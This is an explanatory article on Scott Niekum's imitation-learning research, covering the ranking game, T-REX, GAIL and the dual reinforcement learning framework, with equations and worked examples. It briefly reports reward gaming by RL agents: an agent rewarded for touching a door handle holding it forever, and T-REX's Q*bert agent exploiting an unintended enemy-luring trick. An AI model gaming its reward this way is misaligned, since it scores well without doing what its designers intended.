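# Scott Niekum's work on imitation learning: the ranking game and dual reinforcement learning

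## Learning a task from an expert without a written reward

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer learns a task from records of an expert's behaviour, usually because nobody has managed to write a formula that scores success. It belongs to reinforcement learning, in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, tries actions and collects a numerical reward. Scott Niekum, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, has written two papers on the subject with Harshit Sikchi of the University of Texas at Austin and others. *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning* (Sikchi, Saran and colleagues, 2022) describes how to train one reward function from both expert demonstrations and preferences. *Dual RL* (Sikchi, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) shows that many existing algorithms solve the same optimisation problem, and derives two new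 algorithms from it.

A reward can be hard to write, even for a task like opening a door. Microsoft Research's plain-language account of the first paper gives the obvious candidate, which is +1 when the door is open and 0 otherwise. This reward is correct but nearly useless for learning, because a robot that moves at random almost never opens the door and so almost always receives 0. A reward for partial progress can also fail, since an agent that earns points for touching the handle may learn to hold it forever.

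Niekum also has a safety motive. In the Future of Life Institute's profile *Scott Niekum*, he writes that after-the-fact fixes will probably not deal with every alignment problem, and that many are best handled while a system is being designed. He lists "reward inference from human preferences" among his interests. In the syllabus for his alignment course, *CS 690S*, Niekum (2026) contrasts standard machine learning, which takes the objective as given, with alignment research, which studies how hard it is to specify or learn one. On his UMass Amherst page, he states his goal as AI systems that are "well-aligned with human objectives" and safe to deploy. An earlier version of the page focused mainly on robots and on deploying them with minimal expert intervention.

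### Policies, returns and visitation distributions

In one example task, a simulated robot hand is in front of a closed door. At each time step, the state $s$ records the positions of the joints, the handle and the door, and the action $a$ is a motor command. A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. A reward function $R$ scores states or state-action pairs, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as possible. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards a policy collects, where a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less.

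The visitation distribution $d^\pi$ records how often a policy visits each state-action pair, again with later steps discounted:

$$d^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\big[\Pr(s_0=s,\,a_0=a)+\gamma\Pr(s_1=s,\,a_1=a)+\gamma^2\Pr(s_2=s,\,a_2=a)+\dots\big].$$

Each $\Pr$ is the probability of that state and action at that step when the agent follows $\pi$, and the factor $1-\gamma$ makes the frequencies add up to 1. With this definition the return becomes an average of the reward over the visitation distribution, multiplied by a constant:

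$$J(R;\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[R(s_0,a_0)+\gamma R(s_1,a_1)+\gamma^2 R(s_2,a_2)+\dots\big]=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[R(s,a)].$$

Suppose $\gamma=0.9$, the reward is 1 at every step when the door is open, and the hand opens it at step 10 and leaves it open. The open-door states then make up $0.9^{10}\approx 0.35$ of the visitation distribution, so the average reward is 0.35 and the return is ten times that, about 3.5. If the hand opens the door at step 5 instead, the return is about 5.9.

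In this formula, the return depends on the policy only through $d^\pi$, so two policies with the same visitation distribution earn the same return under every reward function, including an unknown one. An agent that reproduces the expert's distribution $d^E$ therefore does as well as the expert at whatever the expert was trying to do. Much of imitation learning relies on this fact.

To get close to $d^E$, an algorithm needs a measure of distance. An f-divergence is one of a family of such measures, each defined by a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$:

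$$D_f(P\,\|\,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\Big[f\Big(\frac{P(z)}{Q(z)}\Big)\Big].$$

If the expert spends half its time at the handle and the learner spends 30 per cent, then $f(x)=\tfrac12|x-1|$ (total variation) gives a divergence of 0.2, and $f(x)=(x-1)^2$ (Pearson $\chi^2$) gives 0.16. These measures are all 0 when the two distributions agree. They penalise disagreement differently, and some are much easier to optimise than others.

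So far, the hand could practise on the door without limit. In offline learning, the algorithm gets a fixed dataset and no further interaction with the environment, so it can't test movements that are missing from the data.

### Copying actions or inferring a goal

Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation, uses supervised learning to fit a policy that predicts the expert's action in each recorded state. Its errors compound. If a robot's hand closes a centimetre to the left of a handle, it is in a state the expert never visited, where the policy has no training data, and its next action is likely to take it further off. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, found that cloning did well on several simulated walking and running tasks once it had enough data, but never got past 60 per cent of expert performance with a humanoid body. On a simple reaching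 task, cloning needed less expert data than their own method.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from the expert's behaviour and then trains a policy on it. Because the reward applies to whole sequences of actions, the policy can still learn to move a hand that has missed the handle back towards it. Many such algorithms need a lot of computation because they solve a full reinforcement learning problem each time they revise the reward.

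In learning from demonstrations, the algorithm receives the expert's states and actions, while in learning from observation it receives only the states. A record of someone opening a door, for example, would show the handle turning and the door swinging, but not the motor commands. Microsoft Research points out that observations are easier to supply, because a person can open the door themselves instead of steering a robot through the motion. But they are harder to learn from, because the agent has to discover by trial and error which actions produce the recorded changes. When success is rare, as it is in opening a door, that search can fail altogether.

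### Demonstrations and preferences

A demonstration shows the learner that the expert's way of opening the door is good, but not whether gripping the handle without turning it is better than slapping the door panel. Even infinitely many demonstrations would leave all behaviours other than the expert's unranked. Demonstrations also leave the reward badly underdetermined. For example, a reward of 0 everywhere fits any expert's demonstrations, because every behaviour is optimal under it.

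A preference is a statement that one behaviour is at least as good as another, and neither need be expert. One strict preference rules out the all-zero reward. Preferences are also easy to collect, since a person who could never guide a robot hand to a door handle can still say which of two attempts went better. But each comparison carries little information, and a reward function over dozens of joint angles or thousands of pixels can be wrong in many ways. Sikchi and colleagues give this as the main difficulty of learning from preferences alone. Demonstrations and preferences each provide information the other lacks, yet the standard method for learning from demonstrations cannot use preferences.

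### The adversarial game

That standard method is a game between a policy and a reward function:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\sup_{f\in\mathcal{R}}\;\mathbb{E}_{d^E}[f(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[f(s,a)].$$

The inner step searches a class $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate rewards $f$ for the one under which the expert beats the learner by the widest margin. Here $f$ is a reward, not the convex function that defines a divergence. The outer step adjusts the policy to shrink that margin. If the expert's true reward is in $\mathcal{R}$, the learner's real shortfall in return is at most the worst-case margin divided by $1-\gamma$. The class must limit the scale of its rewards, because otherwise multiplying any reward that favors the expert by ten would make the margin ten times as wide.

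The best-known instance is Ho and Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). They add a penalty on the reward instead of a hard limit, and prove that inverse reinforcement learning followed by policy training then amounts to bringing $d^\pi$ close to $d^E$, where the penalty determines how closeness is measured. With no penalty, the two must match exactly, which would forbid the learner from visiting any state-action pair missing from the demonstrations, and a finite set of demonstrations omits most pairs. Ho and Ermon's penalty leads instead to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, an f-divergence that a classifier can estimate.

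GAIL alternates between two steps. It first runs the current policy and trains a discriminator $D(s,a)$ to output the probability that a state-action pair came from the learner rather than the expert. It then updates the policy by reinforcement learning with $-\log D(s,a)$ as the reward, so the hand earns more for movements that the discriminator rates as more likely to be the expert's. On the simulated walking and running tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70 per cent of expert performance, even from small sets of demonstrations. However, it needed about as much practice in the environment as the expert had needed to learn from the true reward. *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (2018) adapts GAIL to demonstrations that lack actions by comparing transitions from one state to the next.

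GAIL's discriminator represents the expert's goal poorly. Once the learner matches the expert, the discriminator's best output is one half everywhere, so any reward built from it is constant. For this reason, the survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) does not fully count GAIL as inverse reinforcement learning.

The game's loss has no place for a comparison between two non-expert behaviours. Sikchi and colleagues, who call it the supremum loss, note that it is specific to pairs of an expert and a learner, and a little algebra shows what goes wrong otherwise. Let $A$ be slapping the door panel and $B$ gripping the handle without turning it, and suppose someone prefers $B$. The natural way to include this is to add the margin of $B$ over $A$ to the quantity that the reward maximises, which becomes the average of $f$ under

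$$(d^E + d^B - d^A) - d^\pi .$$

The policy now reduces the worst case by approaching $d^E+d^B-d^A$ instead of $d^E$. The preference between the two poor attempts is correct and informative, but using it this way moves the learner away from the expert and towards gripping without turning. This happens because the objective maximises the margin. A preference for $B$ over $A$ means only that $B$ is no worse, which doesn't justify pushing $B$'s reward as high as possible. The ranking loss $L_k$ of the first paper sets fixed targets instead.

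### T-REX: learning from preferences alone

Niekum's group had already built a method that learns from rankings, T-REX, described in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019). T-REX takes a set of mediocre recordings ranked from worst to best and infers a reward that would explain the ranking. An agent trained on that reward might outdo every recording, whereas an agent trained to imitate the recordings would not be expected to. The recordings need not include actions or come from an expert.

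For two recordings $\tau_i$ and $\tau_j$, of which $\tau_j$ ranks higher, T-REX adds up the learned reward $R_\theta$ over each and minimises

$$-\log\frac{\exp\sum_{s\in\tau_j}R_\theta(s)}{\exp\sum_{s\in\tau_i}R_\theta(s)+\exp\sum_{s\in\tau_j}R_\theta(s)}.$$

The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the correct ranking, under what is called the Bradley–Terry model. If the better recording totals 2 and the worse one 1, the probability is 0.73, and training widens the gap between the two totals. Twelve recordings yield only 66 pairs, so Brown and colleagues cut them into thousands of short clips and gave each clip the rank of its recording. Some of the resulting labels are wrong, since a bad attempt can contain a good moment, but the clips provide enough data to train a neural network. Ordinary reinforcement learning then uses the learned reward to train the policy.

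On eight Atari games, with twelve recordings of partly trained agents for each, T-REX beat the best recording in seven. It scored 221 in Breakout, where the best recording scored 32, but 0 in Hero, where the best recording scored 13,235. The T-REX scores are best averages over three random seeds, which inflates them somewhat, but hardly enough to explain the Breakout result. In Q\*bert, T-REX scored 32,346 against 800, even though its learned reward tracked the true score poorly. Brown and colleagues traced the result to a repeatable trick, absent from the recordings, in which the agent lures an enemy off the edge of the board. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the method has learned the demonstrator's goal.

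Most of the rankings came from the games' true scores. When Brown and colleagues instead paid online workers to compare the Atari recordings, the majority labels were right for between 63 and 88 per cent of pairs, depending on the game. T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games, so it tolerates labelling errors fairly well. Its loss depends only on differences between the recordings' total predicted rewards, so it doesn't fix the scale of the reward or define when behaviour is good enough. A policy that outperforms the best recording therefore relies entirely on extrapolation.

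### The two papers

*A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning* addresses the split between learning from experts and learning from preferences. Sikchi wrote it with Akanksha Saran of Microsoft Research, Wonjoon Goo, who had worked on T-REX, and Niekum. It appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in January 2023, after a 2022 preprint. Sikchi and colleagues name two faults in classical inverse reinforcement learning. The first is that methods that learn from experts cannot use existing preferences, and methods that learn from preferences cannot use expert demonstrations. The second is that the adversarial game is hard to optimise, so learners need a great deal of practice. Their method keeps the game's two players but requires the reward to satisfy a list of rankings, one of which is that the expert is at least as good as the learner.

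*Dual RL* followed in 2024 as a spotlight poster at the International Conference on Learning Representations. Niekum and Sikchi wrote it with Qinqing Zheng of Meta and Amy Zhang of Meta and the University of Texas at Austin. Researchers had derived several successful algorithms from different mathematics and credited their success to different causes, which made it hard to see why any of them failed. Sikchi and colleagues rewrite many of these algorithms in a common dual form, an unconstrained problem over value functions. For offline imitation, this exposes the coverage assumption that the suboptimal data contain every state-action pair the expert visits. Data from failed attempts to open a door will often violate this assumption, because none of the attempts gets as far as turning the handle.

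The acknowledgements of *Dual RL* list the National Science Foundation, two military research offices and the non-profit Center for AI Safety among the funders of Niekum's laboratory. Later in 2024, *A Dual Approach to Imitation Learning from Observations with Offline Datasets* (Sikchi et al.) extended the dual approach to demonstrations that do not record the expert's actions.

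## The ranking game: one reward from demonstrations and preferences

Each training round of the ranking game has four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record what it visits.
2. Add the ranking "the learner is no better than the expert" to the dataset. This needs no human judge, because it follows from calling the expert an expert.
3. Fit the reward function to all the rankings in the dataset.
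4. Improve the policy by ordinary reinforcement learning on that reward.

### The ranking loss

For step 3, Sikchi and colleagues propose the ranking loss $L_k$. Write $d^i \preceq d^j$ for the statement that behaviour $j$ is at least as good as behaviour $i$. Then

$$L_k(\mathcal{D};R)=\mathbb{E}_{(d^i\preceq d^j)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{d^i}\big[R(s,a)^2\big]+\mathbb{E}_{d^j}\big[(R(s,a)-k)^2\big]\Big].$$

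This is a regression. It pulls the reward towards 0 wherever the worse behaviour goes and towards $k$ wherever the better one goes, and where both go it settles on a compromise. If the only ranking is learner below expert, each state-action pair contributes $d^\pi R^2+d^E(R-k)^2$ to the loss, and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$R(s,a)=k\,\frac{d^E(s,a)}{d^E(s,a)+d^\pi(s,a)}.$$

Suppose the robot hand can be in two states, at the handle or at the door panel. The expert spends 80% of its time at the handle and 20% at the panel, the learner does the reverse, and $k=10$. The rewards are then 8 at the handle and 2 at the panel. The expert's average reward is 6.8 and the learner's is 3.2, a gap of 3.6.

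That gap is $k$ times an f-divergence between the two distributions, with $f(x)=(1-x)/(1+x)$, and the divergence here equals 0.36. A policy that shrinks the gap, with the reward refitted as the policy changes, therefore moves closer to the expert, much as in GAIL. The reward formula is $k(1-D)$, where $D$ is GAIL's ideal discriminator, so with this one ranking the method adds only a little to GAIL. The reward does stay between 0 and $k$, whereas GAIL's $-\log D$ has no upper limit. Sikchi and colleagues care about the reward's range because very large rewards make training unstable, and very small ones make good and bad actions hard to tell apart.

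Like GAIL's reward, this one becomes constant once the learner matches the expert, with a value of $k/2$ in every state they visit. Sikchi and colleagues concede that their method learns effective policies but not "reusable robust reward functions". They don't say why, but the constant reward is a likely cause. If someone used the final reward to train a second robot hand, the handle and the panel would both score 5.

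### Adding more rankings

The fixed targets make it possible to add other comparisons. Suppose a middling behaviour spends half its time in each of the two states and has a target of 5, halfway between the learner's 0 and the expert's 10. The best-fitting rewards become 7 and 3, and the gap between expert and learner shrinks from 3.6 to 2.4. In return, the extra ranking can set rewards in states that neither the expert nor the learner visits. If the middling behaviour also spent a little time in a third state of this kind, the reward there would be 5. Without the extra ranking, the loss would not constrain that reward, which would depend on how the neural network generalised.

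Sikchi and colleagues get extra rankings in two ways. The variant they call "auto" generates them by averaging a learner trajectory and an expert trajectory step by step in various proportions. Each blend gets a target that rises with the expert's share, either proportionally or along a curve. The experiments use five blends, with the targets rising fastest near the learner. The blends add no new information about the task, and a blend of two hand positions may be physically impossible. Their purpose is to make the reward rise smoothly from the learner's states to the expert's, so that the policy is rewarded for partial progress. The blends are certain to be in the right order only if the expert's true reward is linear in the observations.

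The "pref" variant adds real information: a fixed set of recorded trajectories in order of quality, with the expert always at the top. The total loss is a weighted sum,

$$\alpha L_k(\mathcal{D}^{\pi};R)+(1-\alpha)L_k(\mathcal{D}^{\text{offline}};R),$$

where $\mathcal{D}^{\pi}$ holds the learner-expert ranking and $\mathcal{D}^{\text{offline}}$ the recorded ones.

With more than two behaviours, minimising the loss no longer guarantees that the reward respects the rankings, because the regression fits targets state by state while a ranking compares averages over whole behaviours. Suppose the learner visits three states in proportions (0.5, 0.5, 0), a better behaviour in (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) and the expert in (0.9, 0.1, 0), with targets of 0, 5 and 10. The best-fitting reward gives the learner an average of 4.65 and the better behaviour 4.54, which reverses their order, although a reward of (10,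 0, 12) would rank all three correctly. Sikchi and colleagues acknowledge the problem. In their tests on random distributions, violations were rare when there were many states and became more common as the number of rankings grew.

### Which player moves first

In the two-state example, a policy that fully optimised the rewards (8, 2) would spend all its time at the handle, more than the expert's 80 per cent. The next reward would then be 4.4 at the handle and 10 at the panel, and the policy would switch to the panel. To avoid such cycling, Sikchi and colleagues treat training as a Stackelberg game, in which one player leads and the other gives its best response, and this yields two training schedules.

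With the policy as leader (PAL), the algorithm fits the reward almost to convergence using only the current policy's data, then changes the policy a little. With the reward as leader (RAL), it keeps the data from every earlier policy, so the reward changes slowly. After the overshoot above, RAL would compare the expert with the average of the old and new policies, (0.6, 0.4), and the rewards would be 5.7 and 3.3. The handle still scores higher, so the policy would not swing back yet. Because RAL keeps the old data, its reward also flattens later than PAL's.

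Sikchi and colleagues compared PAL and RAL on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, by changing the task 100,000 steps into training. When they switched to demonstrations of hopping backwards, PAL adapted faster, because RAL was still fitting rankings from the old task. When they instead made the robot 20 per cent heavier, RAL adapted faster. They attribute this to RAL having already learned a reward that held across many states, while PAL's was only good near its current behaviour. They tested only one robot and one change of each kind, so the results are suggestive at most.

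### How much the performance bound guarantees

The main theoretical result concerns an equilibrium, a policy $\hat\pi$ and a reward that are each nearly the best response to the other. Let $R_{gt}$ be the expert's true reward, which lies between 0 and $R^E_{\max}$. Then

$$\big|J(R_{gt};\pi^E)-J(R_{gt};\hat\pi)\big|\;\le\;\frac{4R^E_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{(1-\gamma)\,\epsilon_\pi+4R_{\max}\sqrt{2\epsilon_r}}{k}}.$$

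Here $\epsilon_\pi$ is how far the policy falls short of the best return under the learned reward, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward the learned function can output, and $\epsilon_r$ measures the error from fitting the reward to a finite sample. (The main text of the paper prints $\sqrt{\epsilon_r}$; the 2 appears in the appendix, where the proof is.)

Apart from the 4, the fraction in front of the root is the largest possible return, so the rest of the bound gives the loss as a share of that return. With $\gamma=0.99$, $k=R_{\max}=10$, $\epsilon_\pi=1$ and a very accurate reward, $\epsilon_r=0.0001$, the learner could still lose 96 per cent of the largest possible return under the bound. Nearly all of that loss comes from the reward error.

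The bound is this weak partly because its proof is loose. The factor of 4 could be 1, because with a reward between 0 and $R^E_{\max}$, a total variation of 0.6, say, can cause a loss of at most 60 per cent, and the total variation is never more than the square root of the f-divergence. (They are equal in the two-state example, where 0.6 is the square root of 0.36.) With a factor of 1, the bound falls from 96 per cent to 24. But $\epsilon_r=0.0001$ is optimistic. Hoeffding's inequality, which Sikchi and colleagues suggest for estimating this error, gives about 0.04 for a single reward function and 1,000 independent samples from each side. At that level even the tightened bound allows the learner to lose everything. A single expert trajectory in their experiments has about 1,000 steps, and these are not independent.

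The theorem is still a useful sanity check, since it shows that with perfect optimisation and unlimited data, the equilibrium is the expert's behaviour. It is less useful for tuning $k$. When $R_{\max}$ equals $k$, the bound improves as $k$ grows, but an intermediate value, 10, worked best in the experiments. The theorem also doesn't directly cover the case with extra rankings. Sikchi and colleagues handle that case by asking which $k$ would have produced the same reward without them, and warn that a smaller $k$ loosens the bound. In the example with the middling behaviour, that $k$ would be 8.75 at the handle and 15 at the panel, so no single value works. The researchers hope informative rankings make the policy easier to train, which would compensate for the looser bound, but this hypothesis needs support from the experiments.

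### Walking and running from one demonstration

The main experiments use bodies in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Sikchi and colleagues gave each method one expert trajectory, with states but no actions, and 2 million steps of practice, and ran it with five random seeds. The expert was a program trained on the true reward. The scores below are normalised returns, on which a random policy gets about 0 and the expert 100. OPOLO and f-IRL are earlier methods for learning from observation (Sikchi is also an author of f-IRL). The "old loss" rows come from an ablation that keeps the new code and settings but restores the adversarial loss.

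| Method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker | Ant | Humanoid | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking game, PAL (auto) | 87.1 | 94.1 | 93.9 | 98.9 | 96.8 | 94.2 |
| Ranking game, RAL (auto) | 99.3 | 101.1 | 93.2 | 93.2 | 94.5 | 96.3 |
| Old loss, PAL | 86.5 | 90.7 | 75.6 | 82.4 | 94.5 | 85.9 |
| Old loss, RAL | 92.3 | 96.8 | 94.4 | 78.1 | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| f-IRL | 97.5 | 96.1 | 101.2 | 71.2 | 77.9 | 88.8 |
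| OPOLO | 89.6 | 88.9 | 79.2 | 93.4 | 24.9 | 75.2 |

The most striking result is PAL's 72-point lead over OPOLO on Humanoid, the hardest body, but the new loss explains very little of it. The old loss in the same code scores only about two points lower than the new one, a difference smaller than the spread between seeds. The lead more likely comes from other things the two versions share, such as the cap on the reward's size and the schedule of updates. Ant is better evidence for the new loss, which scores 98.9 against the old loss's 82.4 under PAL and 93.2 against 78.1 under RAL. But the ranking-game rows also use the blended trajectories, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. f-IRL, which the headline comparison with OPOLO leaves out, beats PAL on three of the five bodies.

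The stronger claim is about speed, since in the learning curves both ranking-game variants reach good performance with less practice than the versions with the old loss, which are about level with OPOLO. Sikchi and colleagues suggest this is because regression to fixed targets is an easier problem than maximising a margin. Their other ablations point to the reward's range and the update schedule as important too, while the blended trajectories bring a relatively small improvement, mostly in stability. When the expert's actions were also available, the ranking game was competitive with the best existing methods.

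### Opening a door and turning a pen

None of these results used preferences from outside the training loop. "A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning" tests such preferences on two manipulation tasks in which success is rare, opening a door with a gripper and reorienting a pen with a many-jointed hand. Every earlier method for learning from observation failed on both, even with more expert data, and so did the ranking game with only its automatic rankings. With ten ranked offline trajectories added, the ranking game solved both tasks. T-REX failed with 10, 20 and 50 ranked trajectories.

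This is good evidence that combining demonstrations and preferences can do what neither does alone, but it's weaker evidence about learning from people. Sikchi and colleagues sampled the ten trajectories from the training history of an agent that was learning from the true reward, then used that reward to rank them, so someone had already written a reward that worked. Microsoft Research's account calls these rankings "expert-annotated", which could suggest that a person compared the attempts. The earlier methods in the comparison also had no access to the ten trajectories, so part of the advantage may come simply from seeing useful states.

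To test the effect of noisy preferences on the door task, Sikchi and colleagues flipped a random share of the labels on short clips. The learner still came close to the expert with 60 per cent flipped. They read this as robustness, and suggest that the preferences only shape the reward while the expert's behaviour remains the optimum. But with 50 per cent of two-way labels flipped, the order carries no information, and with 60 per cent it is wrong more often than right. The learner therefore probably didn't solve the task by using the order of the clips. It may be enough that the loss attaches some positive reward to states near the handle, which the learner would otherwise rarely find.

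In the same paper, Sikchi and colleagues list noisy preferences as a limitation because the method has no way of handling them. A method can still tolerate random errors on one task without a way to detect them. Human errors may be harder to tolerate because people tend to repeat the same mistakes. The researchers also note that they set the reward-shaping settings by hand, and that the algorithm could cause harm in high-stakes uses without safety checks on what it has learned.

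### Later methods

*Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023), which Sikchi and Niekum co-wrote, drops the reward function altogether. It argues that people judge a clip by how close its actions are to optimal, rather than by the reward it collects. If so, the policy's own log-probabilities can replace the reward in a Bradley–Terry loss, and supervised learning can replace reinforcement learning. The paper cites the ranking game among methods shown only on low-dimensional states, and trains its own method from images as well. Results with real human preferences, 100 or 500 per dataset, were mixed: the method scored 109 against 89 for a reward-learning baseline on one Hopper dataset, but 48 against 72 on one Walker dataset. The clearest descendant in language modelling is DITTO, introduced in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and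 colleagues, 2024), which cites the ranking game for its set-up. DITTO takes fewer than ten writing samples from a user and ranks them above the model's current outputs, which it ranks above those of earlier checkpoints. It keeps the ranking game's automatic "expert beats learner" rankings but uses no separate human preferences. In a study with 16 people, its win rate was 23.9 points higher than that of prompting with examples.

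Other groups combine demonstrations and preferences differently. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, fit one language-model reward to both kinds of data by maximum likelihood. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, rank good demonstrations above the agent's behaviour and failed ones below it, and add preferences to the same loss; their feedback is also synthetic. The standard pipeline for language models still trains on demonstrations first and preferences afterwards, according to Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. A more basic objection is that rankings are often hard to get when demonstrators are good at different things, as Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inverse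 Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, which cites the ranking game. Their method instead requires someone to supply an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal.

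## Dual reinforcement learning: one problem behind many algorithms

The ranking game needs fresh practice in every round. *Dual RL* is mostly about offline learning, where the main danger is that the policy chooses actions missing from the data, whose value it can only guess. Sikchi and colleagues therefore start from an objective that credits a policy for its reward and charges it for straying from the data:

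$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[R(s,a)]-\alpha\,D_f(d^\pi\,\|\,d^O).$$

Here $d^O$ is the visitation distribution of the data, and $\alpha$ sets the price of straying.

### From constraints to multipliers

The policy enters this objective only through $d^\pi$, so one can search over distributions $d$ directly. But no policy can produce an arbitrary distribution. A robot hand cannot spend half its time turning a handle that it never reaches. The achievable distributions are the non-negative ones that satisfy a flow constraint in every state:

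$$\sum_a d(s,a)=\gamma\sum_{u,b}p(s\mid u,b)\,d(u,b)+(1-\gamma)\,d_0(s).$$

The left side is how often the agent is in state $s$. The right side is how often it arrives there by taking an action $b$ in an earlier state $u$ (with transition probability $p$) or starts there (with probability $d_0$). Without the divergence term, the problem is a linear programme that A. S. Manne published in 1960.

The next step attaches a multiplier $V(s)$ to each constraint, which works as a price on any imbalance between the two sides. Collecting the terms gives

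$$\min_V\max_{d\ge 0}\;(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{d_0}[V(s)]+\mathbb{E}_{d}[\delta_V(s,a)]-\alpha D_f(d\,\|\,d^O),$$

where $\delta_V(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]-V(s)$ measures how much better an action turns out than $V(s)$ predicted.

The middle term is still an average over $d$, which an offline learner cannot sample. To get around this, write $d$ as the data distribution times a ratio, $d=w\,d^O$. The last two terms become the data average of $w\,\delta_V-\alpha f(w)$, and the best $w$ for each state-action pair no longer depends on any other pair. The convex conjugate gives the result of that choice:

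$$f^*(y)=\max_x\,[xy-f(x)].$$

If each unit of $x$ earns $y$ and producing $x$ units costs $f(x)$, then $f^*(y)$ is the largest possible profit. Substituting it removes $d$ altogether and leaves the form that Sikchi and colleagues call dual-V:

$$\min_V\;(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{d_0}[V(s)]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{d^O}\big[f_p^*\big(\delta_V(s,a)/\alpha\big)\big].$$

The subscript $p$ restricts $x$ to non-negative values, since a visitation frequency cannot be negative. Every average is now over starting states or logged transitions. The solution also yields the ratio $w$, and cloning the logged actions with weights $w$ gives a policy. Multiplying $d^O$ by a ratio leaves it at zero wherever it was zero, so the solution never relies on actions missing from the data.

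Dual-Q comes from fixing a policy and writing one constraint for each state-action pair:

$$\max_\pi\min_Q\;(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{d_0,\pi}[Q(s,a)]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{d^O}\big[f^*\big((R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[Q(s',a')]-Q(s,a))/\alpha\big)\big].$$

These constraints leave only one possible distribution, $d^\pi$, so the inner problem evaluates the policy and the outer one improves it. Dual-V needs a single minimisation and scores only logged actions, whereas dual-Q also has to score the policy's next action $a'$, which may not be in the data.

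Little of this mathematics was new. *DualDICE* (2019) had already shown how to use logged transitions to estimate the ratio between a policy's visitation distribution and that of the data, and Ofir Nachum and Bo Dai set out the general duality framework in 2020. Sikchi and colleagues rederive it with Lagrange multipliers, which they find easier to explain. Their contribution is to fit many later algorithms into the framework.

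### A one-step example

Suppose a task has one state and two actions, with rewards 1 and 0, and ends after one action. Each action makes up half of the data. Let $f(x)=(x-1)^2$, which gives the $\chi^2$ divergence, and let $\alpha=1$.

To solve the problem directly, let $x$ be the frequency of the better action. The average reward is $x$ and the divergence is $(2x-1)^2$. The reward minus the divergence is largest at $x=0.625$, where it equals $0.625-0.0625=0.5625$. The two actions therefore have frequencies 0.625 and 0.375.

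For the dual, the conjugate is $f^*(y)=y+y^2/4$, and the problem is to minimise

$$V+\tfrac12 f^*(1-V)+\tfrac12 f^*(-V)=\tfrac12+\tfrac18\big[(1-V)^2+V^2\big].$$

The minimum is again 0.5625, at $V=0.5$. The ratios are $1+\delta_V/2$, or 1.25 and 0.75, and multiplying the data's frequencies by them gives 0.625 and 0.375 as before.

The agent still picks the worse action more than a third of the time because $\alpha=1$ penalizes straying heavily. At $\alpha=0.25$ it always picks the better one. Below 0.25, the restriction to non-negative ratios starts to matter. At $\alpha=0.1$, the unrestricted conjugate would give ratios of 3.5 and −1.5, while $f_p^*$ gives 2 and 0. Some published methods, such as SMODICE, omit the restriction.

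### IQ-Learn, CQL and XQL

**IQ-Learn** imitates an expert from demonstrations alone. Its inventors derived it by a change of variables between rewards and Q-functions. To get it from dual-Q, set the reward to zero everywhere and let the expert's distribution $d^E$ take the place of $d^O$. The objective shrinks to $-\alpha D_f(d^\pi\,\|\,d^E)$, and its dual is

$$\max_\pi\min_Q\;(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{d_0,\pi}[Q(s,a)]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{d^E}\big[f^*\big((\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[Q(s',a')]-Q(s,a))/\alpha\big)\big].$$

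IQ-Learn also adds a bonus for randomness in the policy.

In this sense, imitation is reinforcement learning with zero reward, even though the expert may have a goal. Only the penalty for deviating from the expert remains, so the best policy is the expert's, and all information about the task comes from the choice of reference data. $Q$ is now a set of multipliers rather than a forecast of return, which would be zero for every policy. If the match is exact and there is no randomness bonus, every ratio is 1, and under $\chi^2$ this makes $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[Q(s',a')]-Q(s,a)$ zero at every state and action the expert visits. A reward computed from these differences would then be constant, like the one from GAIL's discriminator.

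**CQL** (conservative Q-learning) is an offline method that gives deliberately pessimistic scores to actions the data do not support. To derive it, put the $\chi^2$ conjugate into dual-Q and write $y=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[Q(s',a')]-Q(s,a)$. The linear part of the conjugate contains the average of $Q$ over next states. Because the data obey the flow constraint themselves, that average and the starting-state term combine into an average over all the data's states. Dropping a constant leaves

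$$\max_\pi\min_Q\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^O,\,a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{d^O}[Q(s,a)]+\tfrac{1}{4\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{d^O}[y^2].$$

The first two terms lower the scores of the policy's actions and raise the scores of actions in the data, and the third keeps the scores consistent with the rewards. Together, the three terms are CQL's loss. In the one-step example, the better action's score falls from 1 to 0.5, because the policy chooses it more often than it appears in the data, and the worse action's score rises from 0 to 0.5.

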